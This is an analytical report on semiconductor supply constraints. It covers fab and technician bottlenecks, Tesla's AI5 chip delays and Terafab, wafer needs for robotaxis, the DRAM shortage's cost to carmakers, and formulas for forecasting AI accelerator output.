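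In the near term, the type of worker matters more than the total number. The Samsung engineer cites a forecast by the US Semiconductor Industry Association that 39% of technician jobs in chip factories could be vacant by 2030, and a McKinsey estimate of a shortage of 90,000 technicians. He doesn't consider this a hard limit, because basic training takes 8 to 10 weeks and a full qualification takes two years. A company can train technicians while it builds the fab. Becoming an expert in EUV optics, or an engineer who can bring a new process to a good yield, takes years of experience that few places in the world can provide. A shortage of these specialists would delay machines and new fabs even if there were plenty of technicians.

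### Could AI speed up chipmaking?

If AI could do these experts' work, it might remove part of the limit on its own growth. To estimate the effect, the Samsung engineer imagined an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that could do all computer-based office work at ten times human speed, and asked how quickly chip production would grow over the next two to three years.

He answered that AGI would raise growth rates by only 20% to 30% of their existing level. He started from an industry forecast that capacity for 7-nanometre and newer chips will grow by 14% a year, which AGI would raise to between 16.8% and 18.2%. After three years, the world would have 8% to 11% more advanced capacity than without AGI.

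The estimate is low because much of the work is physical. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, and new equipment has to run for weeks or months before some faults appear. AI could plan construction better, but the engineer thinks this would save only three to six months. Raising yields also takes time, because a change at one production step can cause a defect hundreds of steps later. AI could analyse the results quickly, but the fab would still have to run the wafers, and each run can take months. Raising yields at the leading edge has usually taken one to two years.

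He expects little more from humanoid robots. Advanced fabs are already automated except for maintenance and repair, and a robot that fitted the wrong seal could cause enormous losses.

The engineer is 70% to 80% confident in his account of the bottlenecks but calls the growth figure a guess. His direct experience is in using AI to improve yields, so his views on that deserve more weight than his views on ASML or construction.

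The baseline of 14% is probably too low for AI chips. ASML's 65 new machines in 2026 add 22% to 26% to the number installed at the start of the year, and TSMC had planned to expand its 3- and 5-nanometre capacity by 25% a year before it raised that target. If AGI increased a 25% growth rate by the same 20% to 30%, capacity would grow by 30% to 32.5% a year, and after three years it would be 12% to 19% higher than without AGI.

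AI could also raise the output of existing factories, which is a better reason to expect a faster effect. The gain would be largest where yields are still poor. For example, raising SK Hynix's cumulative HBM4 yield from about 65% to 85% would provide 31% more stacks from the same wafers. CoWoS yields are already so high that almost nothing is left to gain. Such improvements happen only once, but in a memory shortage they could matter more than a fab that opens three years later.

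Better chip designs could also reach the market sooner. In *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline*, Negele examined the steps between a finished GPU design and mass production on an existing process. He found that designers could probably shorten this period by spending more than is economically worthwhile today, and they would have a reason to do so if AI made each new generation more valuable. The number of wafers would stay the same, but the computing power from each would rise sooner. The engineer's estimate is consistent with this because it covers only manufacturing capacity, and he accepts that AI could advance quickly through better software or designs.

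A more radical reply is that an AI much faster than any human would invent new ways to make chips instead of speeding up the old ones. The engineer names several developments that would change his mind, including simulations accurate enough to replace test wafers, a way to print fine patterns without EUV, and an increase in ASML's output from about 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML currently plans to reach 110 in 2028. It is reasonable for a forecast to 2030 to include gains in yield, machine speed and chip design, but to add no fabs or EUV machines because of AI until manufacturers start building them faster.

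## The processor in a self-driving car and its place in the queue

Carmakers that want faster driving computers now need the same advanced wafers as AI companies, which can delay their chips. For example, Tesla first planned to mass-produce its next chip, AI5, in 2026, but recent reports suggest that it may not reach large numbers of cars until 2028.

### What the computer has to do

In many self-driving cars, the driving model uses camera images, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. If the model runs 30 times a second, each cycle must finish within 33 milliseconds, during which a car at motorway speed travels about a metre.

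Memory speed limits the size of the model a car can run. The memory of AI4, the chip in Tesla's current cars, delivers roughly 224 gigabytes a second, according to IT之家's *特斯拉更新 AI 加速器路线图*. If AI4 had to read every weight 30 times a second, the model could be no larger than about 7.5 gigabytes.

The car also has to stay under control when a part fails, so Tesla's computer has two processors. A company that wants one processor to be a complete backup for the other can't combine their computing power to run a larger model.

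Power is limited too, because the computer drains the battery that moves the car. IT之家 reports that AI5 is expected to use 250 to 800 watts, depending on the application. Two chips at 250 watts would use 5 kilowatt-hours in a ten-hour shift, enough to drive about 33 km in an electric car that uses 15 kilowatt-hours per 100 km. At 800 watts each, they would reduce the car's range by more than 100 km over the same shift, so the higher setting is probably meant for data centres.

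### How the main chips compare

Manufacturers rate these chips in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second. Tesla doesn't publish a figure for AI4. IT之家 estimates 216 to 576 TOPS, based on Musk's remark that AI4 is three to eight times as fast as the previous chip, which Tesla rated at 72 TOPS.

Tesla has given three different figures for AI5's advantage over AI4. In November 2025, TrendForce reported 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS, or five times AI4. Musk now speaks of about ten times the raw computing power, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla’s AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4’s Raw* (2026). Tesla's November 2026 roadmap gives 40 times. Musk has explained that figure as eight times the computing power multiplied by a fivefold gain from optimising the silicon, so eight to ten times is a better estimate of the increase in raw computing power. Eight times IT之家's range for AI4 is about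 1,700 to 4,600 TOPS, which includes the range TrendForce reported.

| Processor | Speed (TOPS) | Process and manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla AI4 | 216–576 (estimate) | 7 nm, Samsung |
| Tesla AI5 | 2,000–2,500 (2025 figure) | N3, TSMC; 2 nm, Samsung |
| Nvidia Drive Thor | 1,000 | 4 nm, TSMC (reported) |
| Waymo's computer | Not published | Not published |

At 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS, AI5 would do about as much arithmetic per second as an H100. The comparison is rough because Tesla hasn't disclosed the numerical precision of those operations, and AI5's memory is probably less than half as fast as the H100's.

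Nvidia sells Drive Thor to other carmakers. Thor uses a 4-nanometre process closely related to Blackwell's, so it competes with data-centre chips for manufacturing capacity even though it doesn't use N3. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes too little about its computer for a comparison.

### How AI5 slipped from 2026 to 2028

TSMC was originally due to mass-produce AI5 on a 3-nanometre process in 2026, according to TrendForce's *Tesla Reportedly Taps TSMC’s 3nm for HW5 Chip*. In October 2025, Musk said that Samsung would also make the chip and that Tesla's "explicit goal" was to have more AI5 chips than it needed. Soon afterwards he moved volume production to 2027, with only samples and a small number of units in 2026 (TrendForce's *Musk Signals Tesla AI5 Mass Production Delay to 2027*). This first delay came before Tesla had finished the design, so a wafer shortage is unlikely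 to explain it.

Tesla announced in April 2026 that AI5 had taped out, meaning engineers had sent the finished design to the manufacturer. For the TSMC version, Tesla works with Global Unichip (GUC), a Taiwanese company that turns customers' designs into manufacturable chips and orders the wafers from TSMC. That spring, 聯合新聞網's *創意股價衝破4,000元 原來是法人看好2027年通吃兩大單* reported analysts' forecasts that Tesla would bring in about 35% of GUC's 2027 revenue and that a new N3 fab in Tainan would help relieve the shortage.

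In late November, Taiwan's *Commercial Times* reported that GUC would put other customers ahead of Tesla's AI5. *Tesla's AI5 Chip Goes to TSMC Affiliate GUC* (Faisal, 2026), the fullest English account, reports that TSMC has promised GUC many more N3 wafers for 2027, but still too few for all its customers. GUC is expected to give priority to Google's Axion server CPUs and Microsoft's own chips. Large-scale use of AI5 in cars might therefore have to wait until 2028, when more N3 capacity opens.

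The news spread widely, but every account traces back to the same unnamed supply-chain sources. The accounts differ on what is delayed. Faisal repeats Musk's target of volume production around the middle of 2027 and applies the delay to cars. 财联社's *特斯拉AI5芯片难在明年量产？* (2026) says volume production itself is unlikely in 2027 and notes that neither Tesla nor GUC responded to the report.

Tesla had also chosen to use AI5 outside its cars first. On 22 November, a few days before the report, Musk wrote that AI5 would go to Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, and that cars would stay on AI4 because it was enough for "superhuman driving". He had said in April that Optimus and Tesla's training clusters would get AI5 before cars did (Teslarati's *Tesla eyes AI5 chip as exclusive Optimus trait, not needed for self-driving* (2026)).

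It is hard to tell how much the shortage influenced that choice. With the surplus Musk wanted in 2025, Tesla could have supplied both robots and cars. But Musk also has a commercial reason to say that AI4 is good enough, since every new Tesla has one. Tesla gave buyers similar assurances about AI4's predecessor, Hardware 3, leading them to expect full self-driving, and Musk conceded in April 2026 that it lacked the capacity. The AI5 case is therefore good evidence that a car chip can lose its place in the N3 queue, but weaker evidence that N3 supply alone is keeping AI5 out of cars.

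### Conflicting reports about Samsung and TSMC

Samsung's version of AI5 uses a 2-nanometre process and doesn't depend on GUC's wafers. Musk says the two versions will differ slightly but run the same software. ZDNet Korea's *테슬라, "AI6는 삼성, AI6.5는 TSMC"...차세대 2나노 칩도 이원화* calls AI5 a 2-nanometre chip, which is true only of Samsung's version.

Reports disagree about who made the first sample. The chip Musk showed in April was marked "KR 2613". According to TrendForce's *Tesla AI5 Reportedly Uses SK hynix Memory, Samsung LPDDR5X* (2026), Korean newspapers took this to mean that Samsung had made it in Korea in the 13th week of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk demonstrates first sample of Tesla AI5 processor* read the marking as a packaging date and said the manufacturer was unclear. In July, *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Samsung's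 version had only just taped out, months after TSMC's. The April sample may have been an earlier Samsung prototype, or a TSMC die packaged in Korea.

One of the Korean newspapers also described Samsung as a newcomer breaking TSMC's near-monopoly on Tesla's driving chips. That is probably wrong, because Musk has said that Samsung already makes AI4, and IT之家 lists Samsung as the maker of Hardware 3 as well.

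Samsung plans to make its version of the AI5 at the new fab in Taylor, Texas. TSMC is supposed to make its version in Taiwan and Arizona, but its Arizona fab for N3 won't start volume production until the third quarter of 2027. Most of the early TSMC chips will therefore have to come from Taiwan, where N3 capacity is already full.

### How many wafers a million cars need

Musk has said that AI5 takes up about half a reticle, or roughly 430 mm². A standard approximation for the number of dies on a wafer subtracts the incomplete ones at the edge:

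**dies per wafer ≈ wafer area ÷ die area − wafer circumference ÷ √(2 × die area)**

**70,700 ÷ 430 − 942 ÷ 29.3 ≈ 132**

If about 77% of the dies work, one wafer provides roughly 100 good chips. Tesla hasn't said how many AI5s a car would have, but Musk has talked of using two of the next generation, AI6, in each car or robot. With two per car:

**1,000,000 cars × 2 chips ÷ 100 chips per wafer = 20,000 wafers**

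A million cars a year would take about 1% of the N3 capacity that TSMC had in mid-2026, or about four days of production. At a 50% yield, the number of wafers needed rises to about 31,000. Samsung's 2-nanometre yield had only recently passed 50% in April, so its version of the processor could need about that many.

The same 20,000 wafers could make about 130,000 Rubin GPUs for data centres, at SemiAnalysis's rate of roughly six per wafer for complete systems. They could instead make about 275,000 of Google's TPU v7s. 聯合新聞網's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追* reports a DIGITIMES forecast of 26 million accelerators in 2027, so the GPUs would add 0.5% to world supply and the TPUs about 1%.

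Both additions assume enough HBM and packaging for the extra accelerators. If HBM supply limits accelerator production, TSMC could give Tesla the wafers without reducing the number of accelerators, because AI5 doesn't use HBM. But an HBM shortage wouldn't necessarily help Tesla at GUC, where some of the chips ahead of AI5 are CPUs, which don't need HBM either.

Demand could be much larger if this kind of computer became standard. The world makes roughly 90 million vehicles a year. Two AI5-sized chips in each would take 1.8 million wafers, close to TSMC's entire N3 capacity in 2026. A million Optimus robots with two chips each would need another 20,000 wafers.

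### Why a small order can still lose

While N3 is full, an order for even 1% of its capacity has to displace another customer's. At a ceremony in Arizona on 4 December, C.C. Wei joked, "I don't have any more wafers to share with you" (Mint's *‘No more wafers’*). AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, followed him on stage and asked for more wafers.

Tesla's order is also a much larger share of GUC's business than of TSMC's. A project that would have brought in about a third of GUC's revenue can't fit into the capacity left over from other customers. TSMC owns about 35% of GUC but doesn't favour it for that reason. 财联社 reports that TSMC looks at customers' credit, advance payments and finances, and that GUC prefers cloud companies because their orders are steadier and more profitable.

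A rough calculation shows how much a carmaker might have to pay to compete. Suppose a Rubin system sells for \$40,000 per GPU. At 6.4 GPUs per wafer, each wafer supports sales of \$256,000. To match that with 100 good chips per wafer, each AI5 would have to be worth about \$2,600 to Tesla, or over \$5,000 per car. This overstates the value of the wafer, because the GPU system's price also covers memory, packaging and the rest of the rack. But even half of that \$5,000 would be a large extra cost for an ordinary family car.

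A robotaxi operator could pay \$5,000 more easily, since it would be 25 days of revenue if each car brought in \$200 a day. Makers of private cars are therefore more likely than robotaxi operators to be outbid for wafers, as long as the operators can reserve wafers early enough.

### Terafab: Musk's plan to make his own chips

Tesla and SpaceX want to avoid the queue. Their Terafab project would make logic chips and memory, package them and test them on one site. Tesla confirmed in July 2026 that it had ordered equipment for a development fab in Austin. In August, the two companies announced the \$16.8 billion first phase of the main site in Grimes County, Texas, which is expected to use Intel's 14A process (Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*). Terafab's chips are meant for Optimus, Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi and SpaceX's planned data centres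 in space.

Construction started in October. It was the largest non-residential building project to begin in the United States that month, according to Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026). Planning documents put the total cost as high as \$119 billion if the companies build every phase.

Terafab has privately told Japanese equipment makers that it aims to process a million wafers a month from 2032, according to a Nikkei report relayed by Newspim. About 700,000 would be for memory and at least 300,000 for logic. The logic capacity alone would be nearly twice TSMC's N3 capacity in mid-2026.

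L'Identità's *Terafab da 119 miliardi di dollari, la mega-fabbrica di chip* reports that Terafab is negotiating for up to 100 EUV machines between 2027 and 2030. Patel estimates that an N3 wafer needs 20 EUV passes and a DRAM wafer about five, so a million wafers a month would need about 114 million passes a year. A hundred machines could complete that many if each averaged about 145 wafers an hour, which is nearly twice the speed Patel assumes but well below ASML's rating for its current model. The number of machines is therefore plausible, though a newer process could need more passes than N3.

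The schedule is harder to believe. Musk is targeting volume production in the second half of 2028, only about two years after construction began. TSMC needed more than three years for its first Arizona fab, despite decades of experience, and none of Musk's companies has run a chip factory. According to L'Identità, the first EUV machine should arrive only around mid-2027, when the first test chips from Austin are due, and a new advanced fab usually takes up to five years to reach good yields. A veteran analyst quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (2026) thinks the project will take five to ten years.

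An experienced operator could shorten that, but Musk and TSMC disagree about who would be in charge. Musk hasn't ruled out leasing part of the site to TSMC, and Intel's participation helps with the process technology.

Terafab is also unlikely to solve the AI5 shortage. AI5 is designed for TSMC's and Samsung's processes, so making it on Intel's 14A would require a substantial redesign. L'Identità lists AI5 and AI6 among Terafab's future products, but IT之家 notes that Tesla doesn't appear to plan to make AI6 on 14A there, and Samsung has a contract to make AI6 until 2033. A cautious forecast would assume no significant number of working chips from Terafab before 2030, with a revision if the Austin test chips arrive on time with a good yield.

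### Do chips limit the number of robotaxis?

Robotaxi fleets are still too small for wafers to be the main limit. A Waymo recall in December 2025 covered 3,067 cars. The Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide each reported slightly more than 1,000 robotaxis around the end of that year, and Baidu had reported over 1,000 driverless cars earlier in 2025. Together, the four companies had roughly 6,200 cars. Even if their fleets were ten times as large by now, equipping all 62,000 cars with two AI5-sized chips each would take about 1,250 wafers, or less than six hours of N3 production.

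Safety validation takes much longer than that. US drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If a self-driving system were exactly as dangerous, the chance of driving *n* miles without a fatal crash would be:

**e^(−n ÷ 100 million)**

A company's cars must drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash before it can say with 95% confidence that they are safer than human drivers, because cars only as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of driving that far without one. At 50,000 miles per car per year, 3,000 cars would need two years and 300 cars would need 20. Companies can get useful evidence sooner from injuries and minor crashes, which are much more common, but a major change to the software weakens the evidence from earlier miles.

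Operators also face limits that more or cheaper chips would not remove. In each new city they need permits, depots, charging points and staff who can help a stranded car, and cars that carry several lidars and radars are expensive.

The case against a chip limit is even stronger for Tesla, if AI4 is as capable as Musk says. Tesla sold about 1.6 million cars in 2025, nearly all with AI4, which Samsung makes on an older process. Better software and regulatory approval could then turn a very large number of existing cars into robotaxis without any N3 wafers.

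But AI4 may prove too weak, as Hardware 3 did. Driving software tends to improve with larger models, which need more memory and computing power in every car. If safe driving without supervision requires a computer like AI5, the shortage could delay Tesla's whole fleet by a year or more, even though making the chips takes few wafers. Tesla would then also have to decide whether to replace the computers in older cars, and doing so would raise its demand for chips well above what its annual car sales require.

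Robotaxis alone will probably not strain chip supply this decade. If the fleet doubled every year from 6,200 at the end of 2025, it would reach a million in 2033. Even then, the cars added each year would need fewer than 20,000 wafers. A chip shortage is a bigger risk for carmakers that want to put an advanced computer in every private car they sell.

### The data centres that train driving models

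Self-driving car companies depend on advanced chips long before their cars reach the road. Tesla's Cortex cluster in Texas had the computing power of about 67,000 H100s in mid-2025. At 40% utilisation, the whole cluster would provide about 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations over 100 days of training.

That is a large cluster for one company but a small part of world supply. IT之家 puts the 8-bit speed of a Rubin GPU at 17.5 petaFLOPS, almost nine times that of an H100, so fewer than 8,000 Rubins could match the cluster's 8-bit speed. DIGITIMES expects manufacturers to ship 15.8 million accelerators of all kinds in 2026. Driving companies can also rent accelerators from cloud companies. A shortage is therefore more likely to raise the cost of training a driving model than to make it impossible, although a company without reserved capacity may have to run fewer experiments.

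Waymo has an advantage because its parent company designs TPUs and reserves large amounts of manufacturing capacity for them. Tesla has depended mainly on Nvidia and has repeatedly changed its plans for its own training chip. The first, Dojo D1, stored data in SRAM, a fast type of memory built into the processor, so it needed no HBM. Twenty-five of these processors, joined on a wafer-sized base, had only 11 gigabytes of memory in total, whereas a single Rubin GPU has 288.

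Musk cancelled the project in August 2025, and Tesla planned to use AI5 and AI6 for training as well as driving (Liang, in *TSMC's AI5 chip paves the way for Samsung's AI6*). The training chips would take few wafers compared with the chips for a million cars. If AI5 can match an H100, a cluster with Cortex's mid-2025 computing power would need about 67,000 AI5 chips, or 670 wafers. It might need more, because training also depends on memory speed and fast links between chips.

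Tesla revived Dojo in its November 2026 roadmap with a new design, D3, which uses several dies, HBM and advanced packaging. Tesla hasn't announced a speed, process or production date. D3 would have far more memory than D1, but Tesla would have to compete for HBM and packaging as well as logic wafers with Nvidia, Google and Amazon, which have been reserving all three for years.

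## How the memory shortage reaches carmakers

Nearly every new car contains DRAM, while few need a processor made on N3, so the memory shortage affects ordinary carmakers as well as Tesla. Cars use DRAM for the screens and navigation in the cockpit and for the computer that runs driver assistance (often called ADAS), such as lane keeping and automatic braking. In 2026 the shortage mainly made cars more expensive to build. As of early December, there was no confirmed case of a large carmaker losing production because it couldn't get DRAM.

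### Small buyers of old memory

Carmakers buy too little memory to have much influence on the companies that make it. *Automakers say new car prices are likely to rise* (Seo, 2026) puts carmakers' share of DRAM demand at about 10% and cites a forecast by the consultancy AlixPartners that AI's share will grow from 32% in 2025 to 48% by 2028.

Even 10% is probably too high an estimate of cars' share of the DRAM market. Seo also reports that in late 2025 a Chinese car contained just over \$70 of memory and a Japanese one about \$30. If the world average was \$50 and prices then rose sixfold, the 22 to 23 million vehicles built in a quarter would contain about \$7 billion of DRAM, less than 4% of the industry's \$192.6 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

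Most current car designs also need older memory, either DDR4 or its low-power version, LPDDR4, and memory manufacturers are phasing out both. Bouchaud and S (2025), writing for S&P Global, expected manufacturers to keep making these types for carmakers until the end of 2027, and expected supply to run out quickly after that at any price. Yet in their forecast for 2028, the ten most common cockpit designs and eight of the ten most common driver-assistance designs still use DDR4 or LPDDR4.

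Each processor works only with certain types of memory, so a carmaker that switches from LPDDR4 to LPDDR5 may also need a new processor, circuit board and software. It then has to show that the whole system works safely. Bouchaud and S thought two years would be enough for the change, but Seo estimates two to three years for safety validation alone. On that estimate, a redesign that began in January 2026 would finish between January 2028 and January 2029, up to a year after LPDDR4 runs out. Carmakers could cover the gap with a large final purchase of LPDDR4, but they would have to buy it while memory is scarce.

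### How driver assistance raises the bill

A car with more autonomy usually has more cameras and a larger driving model, both of which need memory. Bouchaud and S estimate that the smallest cars contained about \$24 of DRAM in 2025, while premium cars with advanced cockpits and autonomy features had more than \$150. If DRAM prices rose to six times their 2025 level, the small car would cost \$120 more to make and the premium car more than \$750 more.

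Bosch, the German car-parts supplier, has published higher estimates of 2027 price rises for DDR memory, printed circuit boards and ceramic capacitors, according to Yicai Global's *Rising Memory, Chip Prices Eat Into China's Auto Industry Profits* (2026).

| Type of car | Added cost per car in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Petrol car with basic driver assistance | \$300–450 |
| Electric car with some advanced driving features and a better cockpit | \$600–1,200 |
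| Car with advanced driver assistance and a high-end cockpit chip | \$1,500–3,000 |
| Car with the highest specification for both | \$3,000–3,750 |

The top figure is hard to explain with \$150 of DRAM per car. Bosch may be assuming several times as much memory, or large price rises for the other two components. Bosch also sells these systems to carmakers, so it benefits if they expect higher prices. But the pattern across the rows is believable because it follows the amount of electronics in each car.

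Chinese carmakers have little room to absorb such costs. An executive at one of them gave the example of a cost of 5,000 yuan (\$750) per car, which is 3.2% of the average price of an electric or plug-in hybrid car in China in October. The profit margin of the country's car industry was only 3.3% in the first three quarters. S&P Global (2026) considers Tesla and China's electric-car start-ups the most exposed, because advanced displays and automated driving are standard in their cars.

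### What carmakers have paid

By January 2026, LPDDR4 for cars cost about 70% more than a year earlier, according to S&P Global. Bouchaud and S had expected new contracts in 2026 to cost 70% to 100% more than in 2025, a forecast that now looks too low. *Automobilių gamintojams*, a Lithuanian report by tv3.lt, cites a study by the consultancy Berylls that found DDR4 prices rose about 196% between 2025 and 2026. In June, the chairman of the Chinese carmaker Seres spoke of a fivefold rise in the price of car memory. The sixfold rise that Morgan Stanley calculated in July is for DRAM in general, and a carmaker with an existing contract may have paid much less.

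The large carmakers report memory together with other costs:

| Company | First estimate of added costs | Latest estimate | Expected adjusted profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM, 2026 | \$1–1.5 billion | About \$2 billion | \$14.5–15.5 billion |
| Ford, 2026 | About \$1 billion | Nearly \$2.5 billion | \$10.5–11 billion |
| Honda, year to March 2027 | ¥360 billion | ¥360 billion | ¥1,300 billion |

The early figures for GM and Ford come from ArcaMax (2026). GM's included DRAM, metals and currency effects, and Ford's covered DRAM and general inflation. Honda's estimate includes copper, aluminium and precious metals, according to AlphaSense's *HONDA MOTOR CO LTD Earnings* (2026).

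The later increases are a poor measure of memory costs because other costs contributed to them. GM added \$400 million to its estimate in October because the war in and near Iran had raised commodity and shipping costs, according to IndustryWeek's *GM CFO*. Ford blamed copper, steel and fuel as well as chips, according to trend's *Ford übertrifft Gewinnerwartungen im Q3* (2026). Bosch gives a figure for memory alone. Higher DDR prices have added about €2 billion to the costs of the whole group, which also makes products other than car parts.

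These costs are large, but the three carmakers can bear them. GM's estimate equals about 13% of its expected profit, yet the company kept the midpoint of its profit forecast at \$15 billion (General Motors, *GM releases 2026 third-quarter results and updates full-year 2026 guidance*, 2026). Ford raised the lower end of its range, and Honda raised its forecast by ¥130 billion. Honda told investors that it couldn't simply pass the costs on to buyers because of its competitors' prices.

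### Did anyone build fewer cars?

In February 2026, *Global auto parts makers camp out in Korea* (Chea, 2026) reported that executives from foreign parts makers were waiting near Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories to ask for car memory. Chea warned that the shortage could delay car deliveries in the second half of the year. In July, Volkswagen said its memory supply was intact, and Stellantis and BMW said they had not changed production, according to Carscoops' *AI Is Eating All The Chips Your Next Car Needs*.

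Several factories stopped in the autumn. Ford lost nearly a week of production of its F-150 pickup in September because of a supplier problem, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Ford nâng mức lợi nhuận kỳ vọng* (2026). BMW cancelled shifts at Regensburg, Leipzig and Oxford in November but wouldn't say which parts were missing (Berliner Zeitung's *Teilemangel legt BMW-Werke lahm*).

The best-documented case is Fiat, whose parent company, Stellantis, said on 2 November that a shortage of electronic components had significantly disrupted production of several Fiat models in Italy and might continue into December (Yang, 2026, *Stellantis warns chip shortages could disrupt Fiat production in Italy*). The missing part was a chip in the engine control unit of the Pandina and the 500 Hybrid, according to ClubAlfa's *Fiat Pandina e 500 Hybrid frenate dalle centraline*. The chip was probably not DRAM, because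 engine control units normally use microcontrollers, which are small processors with built-in memory.

The evidence therefore suggests that carmakers paid more for memory and kept building cars. It isn't conclusive, because companies rarely name a missing part, and some may have built fewer of the versions that need the most memory without saying so. A 22% fall in passenger-car sales in China in the first ten months of 2026 also helped by reducing the number of chips carmakers needed.

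The risk is greater in 2027. Berylls found that the lead time for DDR4 had grown from about 8 weeks to 29. Carmakers typically hold about 150 days of stock, or 21 weeks, according to Chea. A carmaker with that much stock and no deliveries on the way would run out about eight weeks before a new order arrived. But a Samsung Securities analyst told Chea that carmakers had enough chips for six months to a year. The upper end of that range would cover the 29-week wait.

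Yicai Global reports that AI and cloud companies have reserved most of the DRAM for 2027, leaving other customers with 60% to 70% of what they requested. S&P Global's *Mainland China's DRAM push* (2026) found that some customers were inflating their orders to secure a larger allocation, so carmakers may not have to cut production by the same proportion. For example, a carmaker that needs 100 chips and orders 150 gets all it needs if the manufacturer delivers 67%.

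### How the shortage of 2020 to 2023 differed

When the pandemic closed car factories in 2020, carmakers cancelled chip orders. Makers of PCs, phones and games consoles took the capacity, so when car sales recovered sooner than expected, carmakers had to wait behind them. Carmakers mainly lacked microcontrollers and the analog chips that handle power and sensor signals. Fabs make many of these on old, cheap process nodes, which gave chipmakers little reason to expand capacity.

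Carmakers built over 10 million fewer vehicles in 2021 alone because of the shortage. Chea estimates that they lost about \$210 billion in revenue, or roughly \$21,000 per vehicle, because they lacked chips that often cost a few dollars. GM, Volkswagen and Hyundai halted some production or shipped cars without features such as navigation and parking assistance. Buyers of the Genesis GV80, a Korean model, waited more than 30 months.

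In 2026, carmakers kept ordering memory, but data centres outbid them. Bouchaud and S argued that carmakers could still get enough in 2026 and 2027 if they paid as much per wafer as other buyers. A carmaker could therefore avoid the 2020 mistake of cutting orders and still lose its supply to a higher bidder, unless a contract guaranteed its deliveries.

The stocks of chips that carmakers built up after 2021 probably helped them keep producing in 2026. Such stocks give carmakers time to find another supplier or change a design, but they can't make up for a shortage that lasts years. Building stocks during a shortage also makes the shortage worse. If every carmaker raised its stock from 8 weeks' supply to 26 over one year, their orders that year would rise by 35% even if car production stayed the same.

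Early in 2026, a Counterpoint analyst quoted in The Drive's *The next car chip shortage is here* (2026) saw carmakers and their suppliers panic buying memory. Bouchaud and S had warned that panic buying could itself interrupt production. Forecasts of memory demand should start from planned car production and the memory in each car, because orders can overstate what carmakers will use.

### Nexperia and the cost of a missing part

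A dispute over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia stopped car production in late 2025, even though the company makes simple components such as diodes and transistors, many of which cost only a few cents. The Dutch government temporarily took control of Nexperia during a dispute between the company and its partly state-owned Chinese parent, according to Auto Dealer Today. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which finish many of its chips.

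Honda had to halt or cut production at plants outside Japan and estimated the damage at ¥150 billion, according to Adnkronos' *Honda Lowers Full-Year Profit Forecast* (2025). That is more than 40% of the ¥360 billion that Honda expects to lose to higher prices for memory, metals and other materials in the whole year to March 2027. The comparison helps explain why carmakers accept such high memory prices, because even \$900 for a premium car's DRAM costs much less than leaving the car unfinished.

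### What carmakers can do, and the effect on self-driving

Long-term contracts are carmakers' quickest protection against the shortage. GM, Ford and seven parts makers, including Denso and Astemo, signed supply agreements with Micron in July 2026. BMW doesn't buy memory itself but has long-term agreements with the suppliers that do. A contract can secure the memory for driver assistance, but it may commit the buyer to pay for chips even if car sales fall. Large companies can take that risk more easily than start-ups, which may have to delay their more advanced systems if they can't get enough of the remaining memory.

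Redesigning cars for LPDDR5 avoids the problem of older memory types being retired. S&P Global found that carmakers who had switched early were less exposed, since memory manufacturers are investing in the newer types. But the redesign doesn't solve the problem of price, because data centres use LPDDR5 too. Nvidia's Vera CPU uses a version of it, and the 1,536 gigabytes attached to one Vera would be enough for 48 cars with 32 gigabytes each.

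Switching to LPDDR5 could help self-driving in the long run, because processors that support it tend to be faster and faster memory allows a car to run a larger driving model. In the meantime, engineers who are replacing the memory in existing cars have less time to work on new driving features. Stellantis's head of electronics purchasing thinks DRAM supply in general could recover in 2028, but carmakers would still need to make the switch, because new fabs are unlikely to make LPDDR4.

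Chinese carmakers may get some relief from CXMT, which is starting to produce car-grade DRAM. S&P Global expects it to supply the Chinese market first, which could later free some of the other manufacturers' output for carmakers elsewhere. CXMT's DRAM won't necessarily be cheap, because according to a Bosch executive in China, CXMT, Samsung and Micron all charge the same prices worldwide and nobody can negotiate.

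Carmakers cannot easily remove features to save memory, because European rules require many driver-assistance functions and safety ratings reward others. Large screens and AI assistants use a lot of memory, but they help sell cars. S&P Global sees slightly more room to cut automated driving, although a carmaker that leaves out the hardware gives up later income from software subscriptions.

Carmakers have so far preferred to charge more for driver assistance or sell it on expensive models. The Chinese company BYD raised the price of its optional driver assistance by 20% in May 2026. GM expects the share of its trucks with Super Cruise, its hands-free driving system, to grow four- to fivefold in 2027, partly because the system will be standard on the higher-end versions of two new pickups (Asianet Newsable's *GM Stock Drops 5% Despite Q3 Earnings Beat* (2026)). S&P Global expects that if memory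 becomes scarcer, carmakers will favour expensive models, which earn more per car, and build fewer cheap ones. Advanced driver assistance would then keep spreading among wealthier buyers but reach small cars later.

Robotaxi operators can more easily absorb higher prices for memory, as they can for processors. Even Bosch's highest estimate, \$3,750 per car, equals only 19 days of revenue at \$200 a day. An operator would still need a secure supply, but its fleet uses so little memory that a modest contract or stockpile could cover several years of growth.

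## Turning component capacity into a forecast of accelerator output

A forecaster converts the supplies of wafers, memory and packaging into the number of finished accelerators each would allow. The smallest of the three numbers is how many the industry can make.

### The formulas

**logic limit = wafers for AI × good dies per wafer ÷ dies per accelerator**

**memory limit = HBM supply ÷ HBM per accelerator**

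**packaging limit = packaging wafers × good packages per wafer**

**output = the smallest of the three limits**

Epoch AI's study of past production also includes packaging yield in the logic and memory formulas, because a failed package wastes its dies and HBM. Better packaging yield therefore raises the logic, memory and packaging limits, so it increases output whichever limit is lowest.

Multiplying output by the speed of each accelerator gives the new computing capacity in H100e. The compute stock follows from that:

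**stock at end of year = stock at start − retirements + capacity installed during the year**

Installed capacity differs from the year's output because accelerators take time to reach a data centre and start work.

### A worked forecast for 2027

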